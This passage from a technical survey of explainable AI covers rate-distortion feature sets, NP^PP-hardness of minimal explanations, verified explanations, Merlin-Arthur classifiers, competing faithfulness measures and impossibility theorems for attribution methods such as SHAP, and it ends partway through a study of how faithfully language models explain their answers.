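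*SSplain* (2025) shows this trade-off in medical imaging. It explains a classifier for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies, using a limited number of pixels. As the limit fell from 75% to 10% of the image's non-zero pixels, restoring the chosen pixels recovered less of the classifier's accuracy, and deleting them did less damage. The chosen pixels also formed fewer connected structures. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) removes the randomness. It calls a set of pixels sufficient if the class stays the same when all other pixels are set to one fixed value. Checking this takes only one run of the network, but it doesn't show whether the class would stay the same with other replacement values.

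Another option is to train the network to supply its own relevant set. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) does this for CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, and the size of the sets depended heavily on how training treated the remaining pixels. When training varied those pixels at random within a narrow range around their true values, the average set contained 9.4% of the image and was faithful 88% of the time. When it varied them over their entire range, as in RDE's four-bit example, the average set grew to 51% of the image and was faithful only 16% of the time. An explanation's rate therefore means little unless the reference distribution is also given.

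The newest variant, *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), explains classifiers of gigapixel images without searching over masks. It divides each image into 256 patches, whatever the resolution, and runs the classifier on the original and on 1,023 randomly masked copies. It then fits a weighted sum to the scores, once over patches and once over Haar wavelets, favouring solutions with few non-zero terms in both cases. The method needs no gradients, so it works on models that only return an answer.

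A weighted sum has its own drawback, because it can give two sets of inputs the same score when only one of them fixes the output. If we switch off random bits of the four-bit function's input and fit a sum to the output, without favouring sums with few terms, each of the four inputs gets a weight of 3/8. The sets {1, 2} and {1, 3} therefore get the same score, although {1, 2} fixes the output and {1, 3} leaves it wrong a quarter of the time.

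## Why the smallest relevant set is hard to compute

Rate-distortion explanation and its variants return small sets of features, but none can show that their sets are the smallest possible. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) proved that no fast algorithm can find the smallest set for every classifier, or even a set of roughly the smallest size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

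They consider a classifier $\Phi$ with $d$ yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. To explain its output for an input $x$, we keep the features in a set $S$ and flip a fair coin for each of the others, which gives a random input $y$. The set $S$ is $\delta$-relevant if

$$P_y\big(\Phi(y)=\Phi(x)\mid y_S=x_S\big)\ \ge\ \delta.$$

A 0.95-relevant set therefore preserves the output in at least 95% of cases. Macdonald and colleagues note that this is the distortion limit in another notation, because $S$ is $\delta$-relevant exactly when $D(S)\le(1-\delta)/2$. For "($x_1$ and $x_2$) or ($x_3$ and $x_4$)" with all four inputs on, {1, 2} is 1-relevant and {1, 3} is only 3/4-relevant. The decision problem is to determine whether a given $\Phi$ and $x$ have a $\delta$-relevant set of at most $k$ features.

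The theorems are about classifiers built from AND, OR and NOT, but they also apply to neural networks. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows how to quickly turn any logical circuit into an equivalent network, using ReLU neurons like the ones for "$x_1$ and $x_2$" and "not $x_3$" in the three-input network.

### A search with a count inside it

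Suppose an image has 784 black or white pixels and we want to know whether any set of 50 is enough. There are about $10^{79}$ sets of 50 pixels, and for each set there are $2^{734}$ ways to fill in the rest. So the problem combines a search over sets with a count for each set, and complexity theory has a class for each of these tasks.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class in which a "yes" can be confirmed quickly with a good hint. For example, it is hard to draw up a school timetable without clashes, but easy to check a finished one. PP contains problems about majorities, such as whether more than half of all ways to fill in the blanks make a formula true, which a few examples can't settle. NP^PP contains the problems in which a "yes" is quick to confirm for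 someone who has a hint and can also get instant answers to PP questions. Here the hint is the set $S$, and the PP question is whether enough ways to fill in the other inputs preserve the output.

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the decision problem is NP^PP-complete when $\delta$ is at least 1/2 and less than 1. This means that the problem is in NP^PP and that every problem in that class can be translated into it quickly. They exclude $\delta=1$ because a single filling that changes the output is then enough to reject a set, so no counting is needed.

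In practice, sampling can replace most of the counting. Suppose we only need to distinguish sets that preserve the output at least 95% of the time from sets that do so less than 90% of the time. According to the paper's formula, 879 random fillings are enough to give the right answer with probability at least 2/3, regardless of the number of inputs. Repeating the test makes errors as rare as we like.

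The search stays hard even with this concession. Keeping all $d$ features is always a valid answer, and it is at most $d$ times as large as the smallest set. The paper proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest for any $\alpha>0$, which is hardly better than $d$ when $\alpha$ is small. This rules out even a factor of $\sqrt d$, which for a million features would allow a set of 1,000 where one is enough. These theorems limit only what a computer can do in reasonable time, unlike limits on the length of explanations that would hold even with unlimited computing.

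### Hiding a formula inside a classifier

The proof of the approximation theorem starts from satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. Nobody knows a fast method that works for all formulas. The proof encodes the formula in a classifier so that we can tell from the size of the smallest relevant set whether the formula can be made true.

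In this example, the formula is "($a$ or $b$) and not $c$" and $\delta$ is 0.9. The classifier has 1,016 inputs: five copies each of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and 1,001 switches. It counts a variable as true only if all five of its copies are on. It outputs 1 if the formula is true or if all the switches are on. The decision to explain is its output when every input is on, which is 1 for any formula because all the switches are on.

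If we keep all five copies of $a$, then $a$ is true. If we leave the copies of $c$ to chance, all five are on only one time in 32, so $c$ is nearly always false. Choosing which groups to keep is therefore the same as choosing true or false for each variable. Keeping the five copies of $a$ makes the formula true in at least 31 of 32 cases, so those five are enough. If the formula were instead "$a$ and not $a$", which can never be true, we would have to keep all 1,001 switches, because leaving even one to chance would preserve the output only half the time.

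With three variables, the smallest set has at most 15 features if the formula can be true and 1,001 if it can't. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 66 of the smallest size would return at most 990 features in the first case, so we could still tell whether the formula can be true. A longer block of switches widens the gap, so the same argument applies to algorithms with weaker guarantees. Three variables are easy to check by hand, but the construction also works for thousands, and the classifier grows only moderately. A fast approximation algorithm would therefore solve satisfiability fast, and P would equal NP.

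### Why adding one feature at a time can fail

Greedy search, the obvious shortcut, adds or removes one feature at a time. It runs into difficulty partly because keeping an extra feature can make an explanation worse. Let $\Phi$ output 1 when $x_1=0$ or $x_2=1$, and suppose both inputs are 1. If we keep neither, the output changes for only one of the four possible input combinations, and the distortion is 1/8. Keeping $x_1$ at 1 makes an output of 1 less likely, because the output then depends entirely on $x_2$. It changes half the time, and the distortion rises to 1/4.

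Greedy search still succeeds here, because keeping $x_2$ removes all the distortion at once. It fails on a slightly larger function, which outputs 1 when $x_1=x_2$ or when $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ are all on. When all five inputs are on, keeping $x_1$ and $x_2$ is enough to fix the output. But keeping $x_1$ alone doesn't lower the chance of a change, since a random $x_2$ still matches it half the time, while keeping $x_3$ lowers that chance from 7/16 to 3/8. Greedy search therefore keeps $x_3$, then $x_4$ and $x_5$, which makes three features instead of two. If the function had a hundred inputs in place of those three, greedy search would keep all hundred.

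Removing features one at a time from the full set can fail too. Suppose $\Phi$ has three binary inputs and outputs 0 when exactly two are on, and 1 otherwise. Suppose also that all three are on in the input being explained, and that $\delta$ is 0.6. Dropping any one feature preserves the output only half the time, so the search stops with all three. Yet the empty set would pass, because $\Phi$ outputs 1 for five of the eight possible inputs. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proves that for single decisions greedy removal doesn't always reach a set whose smaller subsets all fail.

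They also show that the difficulty disappears if we average over all the inputs that might need explaining, because keeping more features never lowers the average chance of preserving the output. For the two-bit function, that chance is 5/8 with no features kept, 3/4 with either one and 1 with both. Greedy removal then works, and if the reference distribution is a fixed dataset, it is fast for any model that runs fast. But the result is a list of features that matter across the dataset, so a rejected job applicant couldn't learn from it which facts about them decided the outcome.

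### Decision trees and linear models

Barceló and colleagues compared how hard the same questions are to answer for different kinds of model. In their version of the problem, a sufficient set must preserve the output for every filling, so $\delta$ is 1.

| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Multilayer ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ inputs flip the output? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
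| Is this set sufficient? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most $k$ features? | NP-complete | fast | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many fillings give the output 1? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A problem is in coNP if a hint makes a "no" answer quick to confirm. #P is the counting version of NP, and $\Sigma_2^p$ contains searches in which each check may itself require solving an NP problem. For a linear classifier, a small sufficient set is easy to find, because we can rank the features by how strongly each one pushes towards the output and keep the top $k$.

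Networks are at least as hard as the other models on every question, which fits their reputation. The result for decision trees is more surprising, because people can read a tree by following the path from its root to the answer. The tests on that path are already a sufficient set, though not always the smallest. So the difficulty of finding the smallest set is a poor measure of how opaque a model is.

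Allowing some errors doesn't make the problem easier for decision trees. According to the survey of earlier results in Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), approximating the smallest $\delta$-relevant set within $d^{1-\alpha}$ is NP-hard for them as well. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) shows that for trees and several other kinds of classifier, a computer can quickly find a set that meets a weaker condition, that no single feature can be dropped from it. In the three-bit example, the full set meets this condition even though the empty set would have been enough.

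### Are trained networks easier?

Real networks may be much easier to explain than the theorems suggest, because they aren't trained to hide a formula behind 1,001 switches. Wäldchen and colleagues note that their analysis is worst-case, and that people routinely solve optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general. The theorems rule out a fast method with a guarantee for all networks, but they don't establish how hard any particular network is to explain.

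An earlier result, which Koriche and colleagues attribute to Blanc, Lange and Tan, supports the optimistic view. If a shallow decision tree agrees with a classifier on most inputs, then the features on the tree's path for a random input are usually a relevant set. Explanations for such a classifier are therefore easy to find on average. This probably doesn't help much with photographs, because a shallow tree that tests single pixels is unlikely to approximate a good image classifier.

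Experiments with verifiers, programs that try to prove facts about a network, are less encouraging. A verified explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the class as long as no other feature changes by more than $\epsilon$. Under this strict definition, adding features never breaks the guarantee, so removing them one at a time does lead to a minimal set, from which no feature can be dropped. But a minimal set isn't always the smallest. For "$x_1$ or ($x_2$ and $x_3$)" with all inputs on, {2, 3} is minimal, but {1} is smaller.

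Removing a feature from the explanation requires a proof, and proofs about networks can take exponential time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) tried this on networks with about 230,000 ReLUs, giving the verifier 60 seconds per query. On MNIST, an explanation took four hours on average and kept 452 of the 784 pixels. On CIFAR-10, it took seven hours and kept 731 features. The verifier never found a change that flipped the class, so features stayed in the explanation only because it ran out of time, and many of them may be unnecessary.

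The paper therefore proposes a looser definition, in which undecided features may also vary while the verifier tests the others. The verifier can then search a wider range of changes for ones that flip the class. On MNIST it found such changes for 207 of the 457 pixels kept, in about 74 minutes per image. These figures are averages over only three images per dataset. The networks had also been trained to be verifiably robust, so ordinary networks of that size may well be harder to verify. The experiments concern guarantees against every allowed change, so they don't show how close heuristics for random fillings come to the smallest set.

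### Faster proofs

Checking features one at a time is slow, but it isn't safe to free two pixels together just because each is harmless alone. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, get around this with a cheap upper bound on how far any rival class could pull ahead of the predicted one. The bound is a sum with one term for each free pixel, so it covers their combined effect:

1. Compute the most that each pixel could add to each rival's score relative to the predicted class.
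2. Free the pixels that add least, for as long as the total shows that no rival can overtake.
3. Recompute the bound, which is tighter now that fewer pixels remain undecided, and repeat.
4. Test the leftover pixels individually.

Because the bound is conservative, FAME may keep pixels it could have freed. A final run of VERIX+, an earlier method that uses an exact verifier, can remove them. The table gives average sizes and times for two fully connected and two convolutional networks. GTSRB is a set of traffic sign photographs.

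| Network | VERIX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

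FAME was faster on all four networks, and its sets were smaller on three of them. Minimal sets can still vary considerably in size. On the fully connected MNIST network, they averaged 280 pixels with one method and 224 with the other. Even 224 pixels is a long explanation, and it guarantees that the prediction stays the same only when the other pixels change by no more than 5% of the brightness range.

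### Weighted sums with an error bound

Koriche and colleagues replace the set with a weighted sum of at most $k$ features that must equal the model's output for the given input. In their example, a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%, and the explanation is that a low debt ratio contributes −3 points and a short credit history contributes +11. A list of the two features would omit these amounts.

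A good explanation of this kind has a low relevance error, meaning that the model gives similar outputs to all inputs with the same weighted sum. Minimising this error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks. The paper minimises the fidelity error instead, which is the average squared gap between the sum and the model's output on random inputs near $x$. It proves that

$$\text{relevance error}\ \le\ (1+e^{-\sigma})^k\times\text{fidelity error},$$

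where a larger $\sigma$ keeps the random inputs closer to $x$.

A random input agrees with $x$ on all $k$ features, and so has the same weighted sum, with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$. The average error over inputs with that sum therefore can't exceed the overall average error divided by this probability, which gives the bound. With four features, this division multiplies the overall average by 16 when $\sigma=0$, which makes every input equally likely, and by about 1.2 when $\sigma=3$, where each feature flips about 5% of the time.

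An exact solver finds the best weights for a sample of inputs within seconds on small and medium problems, and a faster approximate method handles large ones. Both had lower relevance error than LIME in the paper's tests. But the guarantee is weak when the fit is poor. This happens, for example, when the output depends on whether an odd number of twenty inputs are on, because no short sum fits that function well over the whole input space.

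### Training a classifier to be explainable

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) train a new network that receives only a few features of each input, instead of explaining an existing network. The new network is a classifier called Arthur, after a protocol in complexity theory. One program, Merlin, picks features meant to lead Arthur to the correct class, and another, Morgana, picks features meant to lead it to the wrong one. Arthur receives the features without any label showing which program picked them, and can output "don't know" instead of a class.

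Morgana's role is to prevent Merlin and Arthur from using uninformative features as a code. Suppose pictures of boats and pictures of islands both contain sea and sky. Merlin could send sea for every boat and sky for every island, and Arthur would always be right, although neither feature distinguishes the classes. Morgana can exploit this code by sending the sky from a picture of a boat, which Arthur would classify as an island. To avoid such errors, Arthur has to stop relying on sea and sky, and Merlin has to send something that only boats have when the picture shows a boat.

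Two measurable error rates then limit how uninformative Merlin's features can be. In each class, Arthur fails to name the correct class from Merlin's features at most a share $\epsilon_c$ of the time, and Morgana fools him at most a share $\epsilon_s$ of the time. The precision of a feature is the probability that another input containing it has the same class. If the two classes are equally common, Merlin's average precision is at least

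$$1-\epsilon_c-\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1-\epsilon_c+\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha}.$$

With both error rates at 5% and $\kappa=\alpha=1$, this guarantees a precision of 90%. With $\kappa=6$, the guarantee drops to 71%.

The number $\kappa$ measures a property of the data that the paper illustrates with pictures of fish and fruit. One class consists of six pictures with a different fish in each, plus one picture of six fruits. The other consists of six pictures with a different fruit in each, plus one picture of all six fish. Every fish appears once in each class, so its precision is only 50%. Yet Arthur can treat fish as the sign of one class and fruit as the sign of the other, and misclassify only the two pictures that show six objects. In this example $\kappa$ is 6. It is hard to calculate for real datasets, and the paper has to assume that it is small.

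On pairs of MNIST digits, the guaranteed precision was always below the measured precision, as it should be. It was close for large sets of pixels and much too low for very small ones. Another test used census data. The classifier was trained to accept only men, and Merlin was penalized for revealing sex as the reason. Without Morgana, Merlin hid it by sending the education feature for men and the working-hours feature for women. When training also required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to revealing sex. A heavier penalty made Merlin hide it again, but accuracy then fell to 45%, so the discrimination stopped working.

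The guarantee covers only two classes, and it doesn't show that Merlin's features are the fewest possible. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies the same approach to encoded concepts, but the guarantees it cites still cover only two classes. The guarantee also depends on $\alpha$, which compares Morgana's success at finding misleading features with Merlin's success at finding convincing ones. An auditor checking a company's hiring classifier this way would need a Morgana about as powerful as the company's Merlin, because a weak one could miss the cheating.

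## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

The methods described so far search for short explanations that preserve a model's output. This is one way for an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model really does. Faithfulness can also be judged in other ways, and the choice can change which of two explanations counts as better.

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how sensible an explanation seems to its reader. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that a readable, persuasive explanation can still misdescribe how the model decided. A network need not rely on the features a person would use. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, give the example of an image classifier that recognises rabbits. An earlier method identified the head as the most important concept, as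 most people would. Their own method, which also requires the extracted concepts to preserve the classifier's predictions, identified the fur.

Faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the model is right. Suppose a classifier diagnoses pneumonia from a watermark on the X-ray. "It relied on the watermark" is then a faithful explanation of a bad decision. An explanation that cites the patient's lungs would be medically plausible but false, and it wouldn't help a developer fix the classifier.

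### Same answers, different workings

Suppose two programs each add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The first looks up the answer in a table of 10,000 entries. The second adds the units, carries a one if necessary, and then adds the tens. They always give the same answer, so "it returns the sum" is faithful to the input-output function of both. "It carries a one" is faithful to the mechanism of the second program but false of the first.

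The mechanism matters when the program breaks or someone wants to change it, but not for predicting the answers of a working program. A wrong entry in the table makes one sum wrong. If the column program stops carrying from the units to the tens, 4,500 of the 10,000 sums come out wrong, because 45 of the 100 pairs of units digits add up to ten or more.

Common measures of faithfulness can't distinguish the two programs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) puts eight of them into a common form. All eight use only the model's scores on the original input and on altered versions of it, so two models with identical scores always get identical results. Testing a claim about the mechanism requires looking inside the network or intervening on it.

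### Three measures and their disagreements

Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the output we want to explain, and let $R$ be the set of features that the explanation names. We write $x^R$ for the input with only those features kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input with those features removed. Removed features take a baseline value, such as "off". Two common measures are then

$$\text{sufficiency}(R) = s(x)-s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

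A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, which means that the named features alone preserve the output, and a high comprehensiveness score, which means that removing those features degrades it. The distortion in rate-distortion explanation (RDE) is similar to sufficiency, but it squares the change in score and replaces the other features with random values instead of a fixed baseline.

The four-bit function "($x_1$ and $x_2$) or ($x_3$ and $x_4$)", with all inputs on, shows how far apart the two measures can be:

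| Features named | Output with only these on | Output with these off | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The set {1, 2} has a perfect sufficiency score but the worst possible comprehensiveness score, because removing it changes nothing while $x_3$ and $x_4$ are still on. The set {1, 3} has the worst possible sufficiency score and a perfect comprehensiveness score. Both are valid explanations, {1, 2} of which features were enough for the output and {1, 3} of which would have to be removed to change it. Doing well on both measures takes three features, so a stricter definition of faithfulness raises the rate.

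Explanations that give every feature a number need a different measure. Infidelity tests whether the numbers predict how the score responds to changes in the input:

$$\text{infidelity}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi\cdot I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attributions, $I$ is a random perturbation that we subtract from the input, and $\phi\cdot I$ is the drop in score that the attributions predict. Low values are good. The result depends heavily on the perturbations. In the four-bit example, switching off any single bit leaves the output at 1, so the best attributions are all 0 if we switch off one bit at a time, but all 1/3 if we switch off two random bits at a time.

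Shanklin and colleagues prove that these three measures can reverse one another's rankings. Their example is a score on four yes-or-no inputs that equals 20 when all four are on and never falls when another is turned on. They compare three lists of attributions. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, only the two inputs with the highest attributions count.

| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
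|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | {1, 2} | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | {2, 3} | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | {3, 4} | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each list is the best by one measure. The attributions 12, 3, 2 and 1 are the amounts by which the score falls when we switch off one input at a time, so their infidelity is zero. But inputs 1 and 2 have little effect without the others, and with only those two on, the score is 1 out of 20. The example proves that such reversals are possible, but not how common they are in practice.

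Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness has no single correct measure. They argue that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete until we say what the explanation claims, which depends on its use. Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed identifying these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved one. Their procedure uses a version of SHAP to divide the difference in the two risk scores among the applicant's factors, then names the factors with the largest shares.

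Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 points of risk, but only in combination, while a missed payment adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure gives the credit history and the credit use 2 points each, so a notice that lists two reasons names the missed payment and the inquiries. Correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. The notice accurately names the factors with the largest shares of the difference, but it is a poor guide to what the applicant should fix. For example, if the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

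### What should replace the missing features?

All these measures compare the original input with altered versions, so someone has to choose how to replace the missing features. Drawing each one independently at random can create inputs unlike any the model was trained on. Drawing values that are realistic given the remaining features can restore the information we meant to remove.

Suppose that two yes-or-no inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always agree in the data, and that a model outputs $x_1$. If we keep only $x_2$ and fill in $x_1$ with a value that is realistic given $x_2$, $x_1$ gets its true value back and the output never changes. So {2} counts as a perfect explanation, although the model ignores $x_2$. If we instead fill in missing inputs with independent random values, only sets that contain $x_1$ count as perfect explanations.

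Suppose instead that the model outputs "$x_1$ and $x_2$", and that both inputs are on. If we keep $x_1$ and replace $x_2$ with an independent random value, the output is wrong half the time, so the explanation needs both features. But those errors all occur on inputs where $x_1$ and $x_2$ disagree, which don't exist in the data. If the replacement values are realistic, either feature alone is enough.

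The best argument for filling in removed features with independent values is that this shows what the model itself uses. Suppose a hiring model decides by sex, in a labour market where occupation nearly always reveals sex. An auditor who used realistic filling could get an explanation that names the applicant's occupation and leaves out sex, because the filling would restore it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers which show that the realistic version of SHAP can give large attributions to completely irrelevant features. Realistic filling also brings in a second model. If we keep only a cat's ears and an image generator paints the rest of the cat, the classifier may answer "cat" mainly because the generator recognised the ears.

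The best argument for filling in missing features with realistic values is that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs is largely an accident of training and affects nobody. A theorem in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) supports this. It covers models with two features that always agree in the data, explained by the usual version of SHAP, which fills in missing features independently of the ones it keeps. Two such models can get the same explanation for an input even if their predictions for all other real inputs differ, because their behaviour on inputs that never occur can make up the difference. A dishonest owner could therefore adjust the model on impossible inputs until the explanation looked harmless, without changing any real decision.

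Both arguments are sound because they concern different questions. Independent values are better for identifying which features the model uses, and realistic values are better for identifying which features let someone predict its decisions about real cases. Shanklin and colleagues also choose the reference to suit the use, and for a refused loan they favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified. Official guidance on the notices includes a method of this kind, while the illustration from Wells Fargo used a much stronger applicant. The comparison should tell applicants where they fell short of approval, which didn't require an excellent record.

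### What attributions can't tell you

People often read attributions as answers to what-if questions, such as whether a higher income would have helped an applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under four premises, such answers from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods may be no better than random guesses.

It applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

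$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, it gives every feature the attribution that feature would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, while plain gradients are not complete.

The question must be about how the output changes when one feature moves within some distance $\delta$ of its current value. The user must choose between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises or that it falls, using only the attributions. The baseline must include some values of the feature outside that range, as it nearly always does. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include models that behave in either of the two ways near $x$ and follow a couple of linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate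 size can do this.

Under these premises, every test that uses only the attributions satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\ \le\ 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the alternative is true. Both are calculated for the least favourable model in the class. Deciding by coin flip gives 1/2 for each, which is enough to reach this limit.

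The proof adjusts the model at inputs away from $x$. Suppose two models each have one input, currently 0, and the baseline is the single value 1. Model A's output rises from 0 to 0.2 as the input goes from 0 to 0.2, and then to 0.5 when the input reaches 1. Model B's output falls from 0 to −0.2 over the same range, and then rises to 0.5 when the input reaches 1. Completeness makes the attribution $f(0)-f(1)=-0.5$ in both cases. A slightly higher input raises A's output and lowers B's, so no rule based only on the attribution can be right about both. With more features, we can make both models depend only on one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to this one.

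Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that made this kind of inference. It took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. The theorem as stated doesn't cover yes-or-no choices such as dropping a criterion, but the inference is unsafe there too. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. If both inputs are on and the baseline is all-off, SHAP gives each an attribution of zero, although switching off either one would change the output from 0 to 1.

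The theorem concerns worst-case models, and attribution methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested the methods on features of 20 test examples. They tested whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They counted the output as unusually sensitive if moving the feature by up to 10% of its range made the output vary more than in 80% of comparison cases. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets. The image result matters less than it might seem, because each question was about a single pixel, and few people need to know a single pixel's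 effect.

The proposed remedy is to test the model directly by running it on altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and we want to know whether a 5% change in the feature can move the output by 1%. According to the proposed formula, five random trials will detect such an effect at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of trials needed rises steeply when several features can change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features.

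This theorem doesn't cover gradients or LIME, but another one does. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can all be seen as fitting a linear model to the network. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood where they fit it and in how they measure the error. Under the paper's "no free lunch" theorem, however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$, the smallest worst-case error that any model of the explanation's type could achieve over all inputs.

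For example, the best straight-line approximation to $x^2$ between −1 and 1 is the constant 1/2, which is off by at most 1/2. So any line that fits the curve closely near one point must be off by at least 1/2 somewhere else. If the network is linear, $d$ is zero and the limit disappears. The theorem is fairly mild, because the neighbourhood with the large error may be one that nobody cares about. But it means that we can't say which method is most faithful without saying for which inputs.

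### How far the impossibility results reach

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is unsurprising, because nobody should expect a sum of contributions to capture a very complicated model. It proves instead that attributions fail on extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features. The criticism seems unfair, since the models Bilodeau and colleagues construct have only a few linear pieces. The paper's proposed remedy, giving a number to a group of features instead of to each one, is more useful. For example, a single contribution from the pair reproduces the function "$x_1$ and $x_2$" on all four inputs, which no sum of separate contributions from $x_1$ and $x_2$ can do.

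Günther and colleagues ask a more general question, which is when an explanation rules anything out. Suppose we know that a model belongs to some class, and we have seen its prediction for one input. They call an explanation informative if it excludes some pattern of predictions on other, randomly drawn inputs that was still possible before. Whether it does depends on the class:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
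|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | functions with limited slopes that also change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with less than 100% precision | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with 100% precision | – | decision trees of any depth |

An anchor is a rule that describes a box of inputs around the input we want to explain, and its precision is the share of the box that has the same label as that input. A linear function with tiny wiggles added illustrates the result for gradients. The wiggles hardly change the predictions, but they determine the slope at any single point, so we can't use the gradient there to infer anything about the function a short distance away.

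These results support the suspicion that explanations of single decisions are only useful if the model is already simple, though their definition of "informative" is strict. An anchor with 99% precision counts as uninformative for deep trees because any finite sample of other inputs could consist entirely of exceptions. Yet an input drawn at random from the box has the same label 99% of the time, which most people would consider informative. RDE's relevant sets are probabilistic in the same way, so they can be useful even though they don't determine the output for any particular other input.

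*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves another theorem, about retraining the same model. When features carry nearly the same information, some training runs rely more on one and some on another. A ranking of these features must then either change between runs or be wrong about some of the models, unless it declares a tie. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way. The ranking changes because the model does, so this isn't really a failure of explanation. But a rejected applicant still has grounds for complaint if the lender's stated reasons depend on a random number used in training.

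### Do language models explain themselves faithfully?

Language models can explain their answers in words, but such an explanation has no list of features to keep or remove. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead measure predictive usefulness, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. If $A_0$ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ is the accuracy with it, their measure is

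$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

An observer whose accuracy improves from 70% to 80% has a gain of one third, because the explanation corrected a third of the errors. A negative gain means that the observer made more errors with the explanation than without it.

They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions, taken equally from seven datasets. Each test had four steps:

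1. The model reads a short description, for example of a patient, answers a yes-or-no question such as whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick another description from the same dataset that differs in one or two features.
3. Five other language models predict how the first model will answer the question about the new description, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it.
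4. The first model answers, and the researchers score the predictions.

Taking both descriptions from real data is one way to deal with the reference problem. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method that edits descriptions artificially, it produced patient descriptions that were medically inconsistent.

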